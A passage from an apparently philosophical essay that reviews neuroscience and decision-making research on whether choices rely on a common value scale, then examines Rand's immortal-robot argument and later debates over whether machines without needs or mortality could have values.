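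An electric current affects more than one type of cell near the electrode, which limits the precision of these experiments. But the first result is hard to explain unless the cells do something close to what the hypothesis claims, since the researchers used the hypothesis to predict which juice the monkeys would choose more often. This result is good evidence that monkeys rely on value signals when they choose between drinks. Padoa-Schioppa thinks that people use the same circuit to choose investments, careers and spouses, but the juice experiments cannot establish that.

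### Hunger and other wants in the same people

If people value everything they want on one scale, the brain might respond similarly to a desirable meal and a desirable holiday. *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared these two kinds of desire by scanning the brains of ten healthy adults.

In one session, the participants looked at pictures and judged how much they wanted to own an object, take part in an event or become the person shown. In two others, they judged how much they wanted various foods, once after about 18 hours without eating and once after a buffet meal. They wanted the food more when hungry in 58 per cent of the valid food trials, and less in 2 per cent.

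The brain results were much less clear. In exploratory maps, desirable things produced more activity than undesirable ones in the middle of the frontal lobes, both for foods and for other things. But these maps used lenient thresholds that did not correct for the very large number of places compared. Stricter tests found no reliable response common to desire for food and desire for other things, or even one common to objects, events and people.

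With ten participants, Chen and Wang could easily have missed a real similarity. A scanner also measures the combined activity of many cells, so even a clear overlap would not show that the same cells respond to holidays and to soup. Perhaps more importantly, nobody in the study had to give up one kind of thing for another. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue that choices involving such a trade are ultimately needed to show that a brain signal represents value. The study therefore does not support the common scale or give much reason to doubt it.

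### What else the cells might be tracking

Hayden and Niv accept that many cells become more active when an option is worth more, but doubt that these cells represent its value. A monkey probably pays more attention to a drink it wants and prepares to get it more vigorously. If so, a cell that tracks attention or preparation can look like one that tracks value. The original experiment ruled out some such explanations, since the responses did not depend on the direction of the eye movement. Attention is harder to rule out because a monkey can attend to something without looking at it.

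Some cells might also just respond to particular options. Suppose an experimenter offers three foods, and a cell responds to each at a different rate for reasons unrelated to value. Of the six possible orders of the three rates, one matches the monkey's ranking of the foods and one reverses it, so about a third of such cells would seem to track value. This is a fair criticism of experiments with three or four options, but less convincing when the amounts vary widely, as they did in the juice experiment.

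Another problem is that some cells seem to respond to an option's rank rather than its worth. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, cells responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think the simplest explanation is that the cells show which reward the monkey prefers. If so, the cells respond after the comparison has been made and can't be supplying the values for it.

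Defenders of value signals have a reasonable answer to this. A cell can fire only so fast, but the same person may choose between ice creams in the morning and cars in the afternoon. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue that cells adjust their sensitivity to handle both, though a full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. When the alternatives change from trial to trial within a session, the cells behave more like a fixed scale. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that a cell's response to one juice usually did not depend on which other juice was on offer. Hayden and Niv acknowledge such findings but think most of the evidence points the other way.

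Hayden and Niv also suggest a test that could help settle the matter. If cells represent worth, they should respond to two pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice much as they respond to one picture that promises 0.2. They should do so the first time the monkey sees the two pictures together, before it can learn to treat the pair as a new option. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this.

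### Preferences that depend on the question

If people valued things on a common scale, different ways of measuring how much someone values a thing should give the same result. Hayden and Niv point out that they often don't. People can also come to prefer something because an experimenter directed their attention to it or got them to choose it once. Monkeys are not fully consistent either. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that monkeys shown two juices one after the other tended to favour the second.

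Hayden and Niv argue that the hypothesis becomes circular if one says that the second juice is worth more to the monkey because it came second. If every change in what an animal chooses counts as a change in what it values, saying it chose the juice it valued more adds nothing to saying it chose the juice. Researchers cannot measure value independently of behaviour, so they cannot easily check whether a cell tracks value or only preference.

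The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that people construct their preferences when asked for them, instead of looking them up. Hayden and Niv take this as a reason to doubt that people consult a stored scale. But Pessiglione and Daunizeau, who defend value signals in *Bridging across functional models* (2021), also think the brain constructs values as it needs them. In their model, one layer of cells represents the features of an option, such as the sugar content of a food, and a second layer combines these into a value. A value constructed on the spot can still be a value, and it may be affected by other things happening at the time. In one study, people rated paintings higher when pleasant music was playing.

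This model also helps answer Hayden and Niv's objection that many cells in the region become less active as value rises and most show no relation to it. If some cells represent features and others combine them with positive or negative weights, we would expect such a mixture. In simulations that matched the weak overall correlation seen in people, between 50 and 66 per cent of the model's cells had a positive relation to value. In one set of recordings from monkeys, the figure was 54 per cent.

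Pessiglione and Daunizeau's best argument for an actual scale of value is that people can rate how much they like a single painting from 1 to 10. A relative preference can't produce that rating, because there is nothing to compare the painting with. Value signals also appear when people judge something else about a painting, such as its age. Hayden and Niv agree that the brain can probably compute values when it needs to, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether it does so for most choices.

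### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

An agent can learn to choose well without storing the worth of its options. Hayden and Niv describe a type of learning program with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic learns to estimate how much reward each situation will bring. The actor stores only its tendency to take each action, which rises when the action turns out better than the critic's estimate and falls when it turns out worse.

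Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always pressing the third lever, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. No agent could get more juice, but these tendencies do not show that the fourth lever is just as good as the third or that the second is better than the first. If the third and fourth levers broke, an agent that had stored the worth of each lever would go straight to the second, while the actor would have to start learning again.

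Hayden and Niv think people sometimes learn in this way. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won money more often, and separately which of two other options lost money less often. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. Suppose the first wins £1 a quarter of the time and the second loses £1 a quarter of the time. The first is worth 25p on average and the second −25p, so anyone comparing their worth should take the first, but people tended to take the second. This makes sense if they had learned to favour the second and avoid the first, without learning what either was worth.

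Someone who thinks people choose by computing values could reply that they had stored the value of each option relative to the other in its pair, much as the monkeys' cells adjust to the range of values on offer. Hayden and Niv accept that this kind of explanation can account for some similar effects.

Learning what to do directly still relies on value to some extent. The critic needs a measure of reward, and if the rewards include both food and water, something has to determine how much each counts. Direct learning also explains repeated choices better than new ones. The fasting woman had never been on hunger strike before, so earlier strikes could not have strengthened a tendency to fast. She had to work out what fasting might achieve and whether it was worth the hunger.

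### One gamble, two methods

People can also choose by following a simple rule, such as comparing the worst outcomes first. Suppose someone can have either £3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of £4,000, with nothing otherwise. The worst outcome is £3,000 for the certain option and nothing for the gamble, so she takes the £3,000 without needing to use the 80 per cent.

Someone else might calculate the worth of each option. Extra money usually matters less to people the more they already have, which he could represent by taking the square root of each amount. The certain £3,000 is then worth √3,000, or about 54.8, and the gamble is worth 80 per cent of √4,000, or about 50.6. So he also takes the £3,000, although the gamble pays £3,200 on average.

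Their choices are the same, so an observer who saw only the choices could not tell who had calculated anything. More than one method can lead to any single choice, so a range of choices is more informative. Suppose both people can now have either a 25 per cent chance of £3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of £4,000. The square-root method gives 13.7 for the first and 12.6 for the second, so he chooses the £3,000 option again. The worst outcome of both options is now nothing, so her rule needs a second step.

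The priority heuristic, a well-known rule published by Eduard Brandstätter and colleagues in 2006, supplies one. If the worst outcomes are too close to decide between, the chooser compares their probabilities, and if those differ by less than 10 percentage points, she takes the option with the larger prize. The chances of getting nothing are 75 and 80 per cent, so she now chooses the £4,000.

In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people choices with these numbers. Eighty per cent took the certain 3,000 in the first choice, and 65 per cent took the chance of 4,000 in the second. Most people's answers therefore fit the rule better than they fit the square-root calculation.

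But this does not show that people used the rule, because a different calculation also fits their choices. If people treat a 20 per cent chance as 26 per cent, a 25 per cent chance as 29 per cent and an 80 per cent chance as 61 per cent, the square-root method gives a higher value to the certain £3,000 in the first choice (54.8 against 38.6) and to the £4,000 in the second (16.4 against 15.9). Kahneman and Tversky's own theory adjusts probabilities in roughly this way. More choices can rule out a particular calculation, but someone can often find another that fits.

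Some patterns of choice are harder to reconcile with any fixed set of values. Suppose a woman choosing between two flats takes the larger one if the rents differ by less than £50, and otherwise takes the cheaper one.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | £700 | 40 m² |
| B | £740 | 50 m² |
| C | £780 | 60 m² |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the rents are close and the flat she prefers is larger. But she prefers A to C, because A is £80 cheaper. No three numbers can represent these preferences, since B would have to be worth more than A, C more than B, and A more than C. If she chooses this way, she is not choosing by assigning each flat a fixed value.

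Researchers can also watch how people gather information. Someone who works out the worth of each flat should look at everything about the first flat before moving on to the second. Hayden and Niv report that people in laboratory studies who can decide what to look at tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next feature. This suggests that people often use rules like the flat-hunter's, though someone could look at information in this order and still add up the worth of each option at the end.

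Whether these rules count against step 2 depends on what "assigning value" requires. The woman who compares worst outcomes still treats more money as better, so she gives the options a value in one respect. If that is enough, step 2 is almost certainly true, but even a short computer program could assign value in this sense. If assigning value means putting everything that matters about an option on one scale, step 2 is a much more interesting claim, but it is probably false of many ordinary choices.

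### Inconsistent choices after brain damage

If people need value signals to choose, damage to the part of the brain that produces those signals should make choosing difficult. Much of the evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that includes part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a 2011 study by Nathalie Camille and colleagues in which such patients chose between combinations of foods. Their choices went in circles, like the flat-hunter's, significantly more often than those of similar people without the damage. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the damage disrupts the ability to work out or compare values.

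Mistakes can also produce circular choices. Suppose a patient ranks three foods in a definite order, and each time he chooses between two of them, his choice matches his ranking with probability *p*. The probability that his three choices form a circle is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Choices that match his ranking | Sets of three choices that form a circle |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 70% | 21% |
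| 50% (choosing at random) | 25% |

A patient whose choices match his ranking 70 per cent of the time will therefore make circular choices more than twice as often as someone whose choices match 90 per cent of the time, even though both have a consistent ranking. An experimenter has to offer the same pairs many times to tell unreliable choices from circular preferences. Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable did this in a 2022 study using artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. Patients with ventromedial damage changed their minds about the same pair more often than other people did, but their choices were consistent with a stable order of preference.

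Pessiglione and Daunizeau had suggested two ways damage might produce circles. Patients may be less able to tell how much options are worth, so that their choices become more random. Or they may value the same option differently depending on whether they consider it first or second. When Pessiglione and Daunizeau removed more than 70 per cent of the cells that combine features in their model, the model produced circles more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance. Yu and colleagues' results fit the first explanation better.

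Animal experiments have given conflicting results about how much the orbitofrontal cortex matters. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off part of it made mice choose much more erratically between juices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off another part, the middle, in rats and found no effect. They had already found no effect from switching off the side part. Their method did work, since it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task. One possible reason for the conflict is that the region does not work alone. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists several other areas that carry value signals and affect choices when experimenters interfere with them.

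Damage may also impair abilities other than valuation. A patient who was distracted, or who forgot what he had just chosen, would seem inconsistent too. Studies of monkeys make this explanation less likely, because damage limited to the central orbitofrontal cortex leaves working memory and several kinds of learning intact. But the damage in human patients is usually large and rarely confined to one region.

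These patients can still say which chocolate bar they would like, and most of the time they would give the same answer again. So people do not need a fully working valuation system to make choices, though it seems to make their choices more reliable. This does not show that people can choose without assigning any value, since the patients may still have some ability to assign it. Pessiglione and Daunizeau suggest that patients with severe damage might judge options by a single feature that is easy to measure. If so, they would be using the kind of simple rule that Hayden and Niv think healthy people use much of the time.

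### People who act only when prompted

Damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can instead leave some patients doing almost nothing unless someone prompts them. They may sit for hours without starting any activity, but they can answer questions and carry out tasks when asked. Neurologists call this an auto-activation deficit.

In 2008, Liane Schmidt and colleagues, including Pessiglione, tested whether anything seems worth doing to these patients. They studied 13 of them and 13 people with Parkinson's disease. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip as hard as the experimenters told them to. In another, they could win different amounts of money, and squeezing harder won them more. The researchers also measured how well the participants' skin conducted electricity, which changes with emotional arousal.

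The patients with auto-activation deficit squeezed normally when told how hard to squeeze, so they were not simply weak. Their skin responded to the different sums of money much as it did in the people with Parkinson's disease, but unlike that group, they did not squeeze harder for larger sums. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected the patients' evaluation of rewards from their actions.

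If this is right, assigning value to an option is not enough to make someone pursue it. It is less clear whether assigning value is necessary. The patients could act on instructions without the usual influence of reward, but in those cases someone else had decided what was worth doing. The skin measurements show that a larger sum excited the patients more, but not that they had compared its worth with the effort of squeezing.

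Patients with this condition lose much of the influence of reward on action and are mostly inactive. Campolo's picture of survival drives might instead suggest that a person who lost the influence of values would be controlled by hunger and thirst. Drives and values seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms to produce behaviour.

### Values that people refuse to sell

The fasting woman's lasting commitment to prisoners is a guiding value. If it lies on the same scale as soup, some amount of soup, or at least of money, should outweigh it. Many people say they have some values that no amount of money would outweigh.

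Gregory Berns and colleagues tested this in 2012 in *The price of your soul*. They showed 32 American adults about sixty pairs of opposing statements while scanning their brains. Some statements were trivial, such as being a tea drinker, and others were about subjects such as abortion or belief in God. The participants chose the statement in each pair that was true of them. Afterwards, they could join an auction where they might earn up to $100 per statement for signing a document that said the opposite. They could also keep any statement out of the auction.

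Berns and colleagues classed a statement as a sacred value if the person refused to sell it. Two areas on the left side of the brain, the temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, were more active for these statements than for the ones people were willing to sell. Earlier studies had linked these areas to judging right and wrong and to recalling rules. Sacred values did not produce more activity in areas associated with reward. The researchers concluded that people handle such values by applying rules, without weighing gains and losses.

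This is some evidence that guiding values do not lie on the common scale, but there are reasons for caution. Someone who would sign only for $1,000 or more would refuse $100, as would someone who would not sign for any sum, so a refusal in the auction could mean either. The main scans also recorded people as they read the statements before the auction, not as they turned down money. The areas that became more active do many other things, so their activity does not establish that people were applying rules.

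Other research suggests that people can weigh moral considerations. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai mention a brain-scanning study in which people made hypothetical choices involving the number of lives at risk and the chance of a successful rescue. The researchers found activity related to value in the orbitofrontal cortex, as in studies of food and money. Both options in such a choice serve the same moral aim, which may matter. Someone may be willing to weigh saving ten lives against a smaller chance of saving twenty, but not to weigh any lives against money.

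People might also use rules and values together, first excluding some options by rule and then choosing among the rest by comparing their worth. The fasting woman could refuse to consider eating the soup and still weigh whether to spend the afternoon resting or writing to a newspaper. Like Sterelny's fixed ranking of drives, this would prevent her from giving up a little of what she ranks first for a great deal of something else. But people who call a value sacred often mean that they would not make such a trade.

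## Whether only beings that can die can have values

The argument that human choice depends on values treats survival drives and values as opposites. The novelist Ayn Rand, who also wrote philosophy, thought that values exist only because living things must act to stay alive. If she was right, step 3 has the relation between survival and value backwards. Her view would also support step 5, the claim that artificial systems have no values of their own, because a machine with no life to maintain would have nothing to value.

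### Rand's indestructible robot

In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1964), Rand defines a value as whatever one acts to gain or keep. She argues that something can be a value only to someone who faces an alternative and can act on it. The most basic alternative is to exist or not to exist, and she thinks only living things face it. Matter changes form but never disappears, whereas an organism dies if it stops doing what its life requires.

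Rand illustrates this with an imaginary robot that moves and acts but cannot be changed, damaged or destroyed. She concludes that the robot could have no values, interests or goals, because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

On Rand's account, drives do supply values. Pleasure and pain give animals an automatic set of them, because pleasure signals that an animal is doing something that helps it live, and pain signals the opposite. People have these sensations too, but need more. A man can know from hunger that he needs food, but not how to grow it or which plants are poisonous. He has to work this out, and he has to choose to make the effort. So Rand could accept step 4, which says that an agent with drives alone cannot choose as people do, but her reason would be that drives supply too few values for a human life.

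In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, the philosopher Michael Huemer sets out Rand's argument as a series of premises and conclusions. The part that matters here goes roughly like this:

1. A thing can be valuable only to some particular entity.
2. It can be valuable to an entity only if the entity faces alternatives.
3. Only living things face alternatives.
4. So only living things have values.
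5. Whatever an entity acts to gain or keep is a value for it.
6. Every living thing acts to maintain its life for its own sake, and pursues nothing else for its own sake.
7. So each living thing's own life, and nothing else, is valuable to it for its own sake.

I will call these lines to distinguish them from the steps of the original argument. Line 4 would rule out values in machines, and line 7 would make survival the purpose of everything people value.

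### Certain goods and breakable machines

Huemer's counterexample to line 2 is a gift of a million dollars that will arrive tomorrow whatever the recipient does. She has no alternative to getting it, but it would still be good for her. A follower of Rand could reply that she will have to choose how to spend it. That reply doesn't cover goods that call for no further choice. If a patient is certain to sleep painlessly through an operation, the lack of pain is good for her although she will never do anything with it.

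A better reply is that line 2 only requires an entity to face some alternatives, not one for every good it receives. The patient and the woman with the million dollars both have many other decisions to make. This weaker requirement is enough for Rand's argument about the robot, because the robot has nothing at stake in any decision.

Line 3 is harder to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), the philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1971 that Rand assumes what she needs to prove, namely that nothing can harm a non-living thing. Real robots sometimes break because of what they did or failed to do. A robot that heads for its charger when its battery runs low will stop working if it doesn't get there.

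Rand might say that the robot's matter would still exist. Huemer answers that a dead animal's matter still exists too. Some nonliving things also have to do something to last. A storm cloud will disappear unless it keeps absorbing water vapour, and nobody thinks the cloud has values.

The fullest reply to Nozick comes from Harry Binswanger, a philosopher and associate of Rand, in a 1977 letter that the blog Check Your Premises later published. Binswanger thinks nobody can tell an action's goal from its other effects without considering what keeps the agent alive. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, and pumping is its function partly because only pumping benefits the animal. An indestructible robot might gather stones into piles and leave footprints as it goes. Apart from what the robot's designers wanted, Binswanger sees no basis for calling the piles its goal and the footprints a side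 effect, since neither benefits the robot.

But an observer could find out by interfering. If the robot gathers the stones again after someone scatters them, but doesn't replace footprints that someone sweeps away, then it is organised to produce piles and not footprints. Binswanger could say that the piles still don't matter to the robot. That seems right, but the robot's lack of a need to survive is only one possible explanation.

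Binswanger's test also implies that some ordinary machines have goals. Reaching its charger keeps a robot running, while the noise of its wheels does not, so reaching the charger is arguably its goal. A defender of Rand could insist that running is not living, but she would then have to explain what is special about living without assuming that only living things can have values, the assumption Nozick objected to.

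### Robots with feelings

Binswanger stipulates that the indestructible robot feels no pleasure or pain, since either would be a way of being affected. That stipulation may be why Rand's example is persuasive. Huemer agrees that a robot without consciousness would have no values, but thinks the reason could be that values depend on consciousness. A conscious robot with no feelings, desires or moral beliefs would have no values either, perhaps because values depend on those. Huemer then describes an immortal robot that loves several people, has a passion for classical music and wants to learn philosophy. It is hard to believe that nothing could matter to this robot just because it will never die.

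Defenders of Rand sometimes stress that nothing can change her robot, including its inner life, so it could not even gain a pleasant experience. Huemer grants that such a robot might have no values. But this would tie value to change rather than life, and a robot that could not change could hardly move, act or notice its surroundings.

In *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (2012), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues that being destructible is not enough for having values, because a robot that had to act to avoid destruction but felt nothing would have no reason to care whether it lasted. He argues that it isn't necessary either, because an indestructible robot that would be very sad if its house burned down would have a reason not to burn it down. Moen holds that such a robot could have feelings even if feelings evolved to keep animals alive and the robot would have no use for them.

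He also gives the example of a patient who can pay $5 for an anaesthetic before an operation. Without it she will be in agony, but she will recover just as well and suffer no psychological problems. She has an excellent reason to pay, although her survival doesn't depend on it. In another example, a prisoner facing execution tomorrow can choose between a lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days. The prisoner should choose the injection, even though he would live longer if he were crucified.

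Moen concludes that happiness is what people ultimately have reason to want. The philosopher Douglas Rasmussen, who is sympathetic to Rand, offers a different solution in Cato Unbound (2010). He thinks that by "life" Rand meant life as a particular kind of being, not bare survival. This could explain why a person might reasonably choose a shorter life over a miserable one. But the robot example is about existing or not existing, and it gives no standard for judging which kinds of life are better. Huemer and Moen both argue that Rand shifts between bare survival and life as a particular kind of being when she uses the word "life".

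In *Rand's Immortal Robot and "Values"*, Stephan Kinsella adds that people act on their beliefs about death, whether or not those beliefs are true. Many Christians believe they will live forever, and they still value things. A follower of Rand might answer that these people also know their bodies can die, and that they have a great deal to gain or lose in the meantime. This answer is reasonable, but it makes gain and loss the source of value rather than death, and Moen's sad robot can also lose things.

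### From what people value to what is valuable

According to line 5, whatever an entity acts to gain or keep is a value for it. Huemer thinks this confuses valuing something with its being valuable. An alcoholic acts to get another drink, so he values it in some sense, but it may be very bad for him. If a "value" is anything that someone values, perhaps every animal values its life, but it does not follow that its life is good. If a "value" has to be good, line 5 is false, because people often pursue what is bad for them.

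Binswanger avoids the confusion by using "value" in only one sense. He says something is a value only if it helps to meet an organism's survival needs. Wanting a thing cannot show that it is a value, because he thinks wants come from earlier value judgements, which may be wrong. So on his view, a drink is not a value for the alcoholic, however much the alcoholic wants it.

This makes Rand's argument more consistent, but less relevant to human choice. Binswanger uses "value" to mean something close to what is good for a living thing. The fasting woman judges that her protest is worth going hungry for, and this judgement guides her whether or not the fast is good for her. So Rand could be right about what is good for living things without having shown that an indestructible robot would be unable to judge, weigh and choose.

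Even in Binswanger's sense, life is not obviously the highest value. People have to be alive to pursue anything, but this may only make life a very useful means. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), which defends Rand, reports Nozick's counterargument that if life is a value because every value depends on it, then mortality must be a value too. Rand's robot example is meant to show that every value also depends on mortality.

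The philosopher Eric Mack objected that someone could regard her own survival as a means to serving God or protecting the environment. Binswanger replies that life leaves no "spare time" for such projects, because every hour spent on one uses energy and resources and, if it does not help her to live, makes her survival a little less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger version of this reply, that any ultimate aim other than survival would lead to death if followed consistently.

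The stronger version is implausible. Moen points out that utilitarians, who aim at the greatest overall happiness, do stay alive. They have good reason to, since they can't help anyone once they are dead. Binswanger is right that projects take resources, but someone who cares about forests can accept a slightly less secure life to protect them.

### How need could make things matter

Some philosophers of biology start from the same fact about living things and draw a more modest conclusion. Unlike a stone, which lasts by staying as it is, an animal constantly replaces the matter in its body, so it lasts only if it keeps getting food, water and air. Hans Jonas, writing in the mid-twentieth century, thought that this dependence gave even the simplest organism a kind of concern for its own existence. He calls irritability, the capacity to respond to a stimulus, the "germ" of having a world,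 in a passage that the philosopher Alva Noë quotes in *Computers Don't Actually Do Anything*.

Since Immanuel Kant, many people have held that the purposes we see in organisms are our own interpretation. On this view, a bacterium swims towards sugar only as if it wanted some. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) proposes to revise this view, starting from the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. A bacterium builds its own membrane and enzymes, which in turn allow it to keep building them. Sugar is chemically just a molecule, but it is food for the bacterium, whether or not anyone is observing, because the bacterium needs it to keep producing itself.

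This answers Huemer's cloud example better than Rand does. A cloud needs vapour to last, but it doesn't build the parts that collect the vapour. There may be borderline cases, but the difference between a bacterium and a cloud is clear.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone is all or nothing. Suppose a cell dies when its sugar falls below 10 units. It has 30, and it could swim towards a place where its supply will rise or one where it will fall. For now it is equally alive either way, so self-production doesn't explain why one direction is better. Di Paolo added a second requirement, "adaptivity", which means the cell must be able to detect that it is heading towards the limit of what it can survive and act to avoid it. An adaptive cell responds differently to rising and falling sugar well before it is in danger.

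However, living things do more than maintain themselves. Rodriguez-Losada Torres (2025), in *La vida como categoría central de la ontología natural*, objects to reducing organisms' purposes to self-maintenance. A mother octopus, for example, stops eating while she guards her eggs and usually dies around the time they hatch.

Need does seem to explain how things can be good or bad for an organism. If mattering requires feeling, it is more doubtful that they also matter to the organism, because Di Paolo's cell could do everything just described without feeling anything. The cell would then be like Moen's destructible robot.

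### Boden's argument that computers cannot care

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, argues in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* that computers have no goals in the full sense (Boden, 2018). She says that people share most of their needs, and that these needs are the basis of their caring. Their goals vary more, but they accept a goal only in relation to their needs. Computers, in her view, cannot care about anything because they have no needs.

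In *Robot says*, an essay based on the lecture, Boden compares AI systems to John Marcher, a character in a Henry James story. Marcher is helpful and considerate to his friend May for years, but near the end he learns that not even she has ever really mattered to him. Boden thinks nothing matters to AI systems either. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her describing a computer's goals as "empty of feeling".

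Boden's needs include not only survival needs but also the psychological needs that Abraham Maslow and other psychologists described, such as the need to belong. This makes her view easier to apply to the fasting woman, who may need to feel that she is living up to her principles. It also weakens the connection between needs and death, since an immortal being could be lonely.

The blog Conscious Entities accepts that no computer of 2018 had anything quite like human motives, but doubts that Boden has explained why none ever could. If motives depend on social life, it is unclear why computers could not take part in it, and a child who somehow grew up alone would presumably still have motives. Feelings such as the pang of hunger might be the real source of human desire. But they can explain why people act only if they cause behaviour, and in that case they are part of the natural world and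 a machine might in principle have them.

A reader of the blog argues that a robot vacuum cleaner's search for a power outlet is exactly like hunger. Another replies that the vacuum is only a clever arrangement of switches, and that we might as well say a lamp wants to light the room. A third suggests that a system must compare its goals with each other in order to care. Some digger wasps leave their prey at the nest entrance while they inspect the inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches, the wasp drags it back and inspects the nest again, and will do this repeatedly. A mammal is more likely to notice that one goal is getting in the way of another.

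By that standard, a simple vacuum cleaner does not care about anything, but a more complicated machine might. Boden would probably say that comparing goals is not enough if the machine needs nothing. But the vacuum cleaner does need power, in the sense that it stops when the power runs out, and it acts to get more. She could reply that this is not a real need because only living things have real needs.

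Her own earlier paper, *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden 1998), leaves room for living machines. It takes metabolism to be essential to life and distinguishes three senses of it. The weakest would allow life inside a computer program. A stronger sense rules this out but might allow some robots with no biochemistry to be alive. The strictest requires an organism to budget its energy and balance fairly complex energy exchanges. So Boden's argument may show that today's computers do not care, but it does not rule out an artificial system that could.

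### Building a machine that wants or needs something

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks a machine could want something if it had the right physical structure. In *Machine wanting* (2013), he argues that wants are physical things or events, not propositions, so no chain of logic can produce one. For example, a program might work out that its battery is at 5 per cent and that machines stop at 0, but it cannot deduce a desire to recharge from these facts.

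McShea proposes that every goal-directed system has a smaller part that moves within a larger field. The field directs the part without controlling it completely, so the part can go off course and come back. For example, a bacterium in water that gets sweeter in one direction often swims the wrong way for a moment, but the sugar all around it keeps correcting its course. McShea suggests that whatever generates behaviour in people is probably contained within a neural field of some kind.

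The field can in principle be virtual, so an ordinary computer might be able to simulate behaviour driven by wants. McShea suspects that a physical field would work better, which might require new hardware. This account does not require a machine to be mortal. But it mainly explains how behaviour stays directed at a goal, and Boden could still ask whether reaching the goal matters to the machine.

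In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested a more direct answer to Boden, which was to give machines needs. They proposed robots with soft bodies full of sensors. Such a robot could detect damage to itself and would have to keep its internal state within certain limits, as an animal does. They hoped this would give it something like feelings, and a reason to care about what it did.

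In 2022, Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in a neural network that learned to recognise pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. The pictures could speed up or slow down the network's learning, so it had to recognise them correctly to protect its ability to learn. The researchers then kept changing which label went with which picture. The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, especially when the labels changed quickly.

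This is evidence that vulnerability can make a learner more flexible, but much weaker evidence that anything mattered to the network. The network's "need" was a learning rate that the researchers had made dependent on the pictures, so Moen's point about unfeeling robots applies to it. His point also applies to artificial agents that earn reward by reducing a simulated bodily deficit. If such an agent "starves", a programmer can usually restore it from a saved copy, so it is unclear whether it had a life to lose. A soft robot would be a better test because its body could wear out permanently.

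### Choices that work against survival

People sometimes risk or give up their lives for something else, which is a problem for the view that all human values come down to survival. Suppose the fasting woman has now gone without food for weeks and continues after her doctor tells her that she could die. She isn't trying to die, and would much rather win and live, but she puts the prison law ahead of a better chance of surviving.

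Rand's ethics can allow for the hunger strike. As Moen explains, Rand claims that people ought to value what promotes their lives, and knows that they often don't. She also thinks that ethics applies only to those who choose to live. So the hunger strike is a counterexample to the claim that people always value survival most, but not to what Rand says they should do.

Conjectures and Refutations quotes a follower of Rand who defends a soldier for accepting a very dangerous mission because he cares more about killing a tyrant than about a better chance of living. For Rand, a sacrifice means giving up a greater value for a lesser one, so the soldier is not making a sacrifice. This may describe the soldier well, but if he can value the tyrant's death more than his own survival, then his survival is not the standard by which he measures everything else.

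Huemer notes that evolution selects for spreading genes and not for survival as such, which is why the octopus guards her eggs at the cost of her life. But what spreads an organism's genes can also differ from what the organism is trying to do, so evolution doesn't show that people really aim to spread their genes, as a defender of the claim might say.

| Action | Effect on own survival | Effect on spread of genes | What the agent aims at |
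|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry man eats soup | Helps | Helps | Soup |
| An octopus starves while guarding her eggs | Harms | Helps | Safe eggs, if she aims at anything |
| A couple use contraception | Little effect | Usually harms | Sex without pregnancy |
| A woman continues a dangerous hunger strike | Harms | Harms or has no effect | A change in the law |

Contraception is the clearest case. People enjoy sex because enjoying it led their ancestors to have children. A couple who use contraception want the enjoyment without the children, and don't think anything has gone wrong when no child arrives.

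A father who dies to save his children wants them to live, though self-sacrifice for relatives looks more like an attempt to spread one's genes. Suppose that he can run into a burning house to save his three children, but will certainly die. Each child carries about half of his genes, so by a rough count the three together are worth 1.5 of him. If his chance of saving them all is *p*, and we ignore any children he might have later, the rescue helps to spread his genes only when 1.5*p* is more than 1, so *p* must be more than two thirds. But a father might well go in with a chance of one in two, and he might do the same for adopted children. The spread of genes may explain why parents love their children so much, but it is not what this father is trying to achieve.

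### Where a value came from and what it is about

Evolution can explain why people have a motive. To find out what the motive is now about, we need to know what the person would do, and what would satisfy her, if the original benefit were missing. People like sweet things because a taste for sugar helped their ancestors find energy. But if someone knows that the saccharin in her drink provides no energy and enjoys the drink just as much, she wants the sweetness, not the energy.

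The same is true of values that people learn. The boy who picked up stamp collecting from his sister may continue after she stops, and then it would be wrong to say that he only wants to copy her. Similarly, concern for others may have evolved because groups whose members helped each other did better, or because helpful people received more help. Neither explanation implies that the fasting woman secretly wants something back from the prisoners. If she would carry on even if they never found out who had helped them, she probably doesn't.

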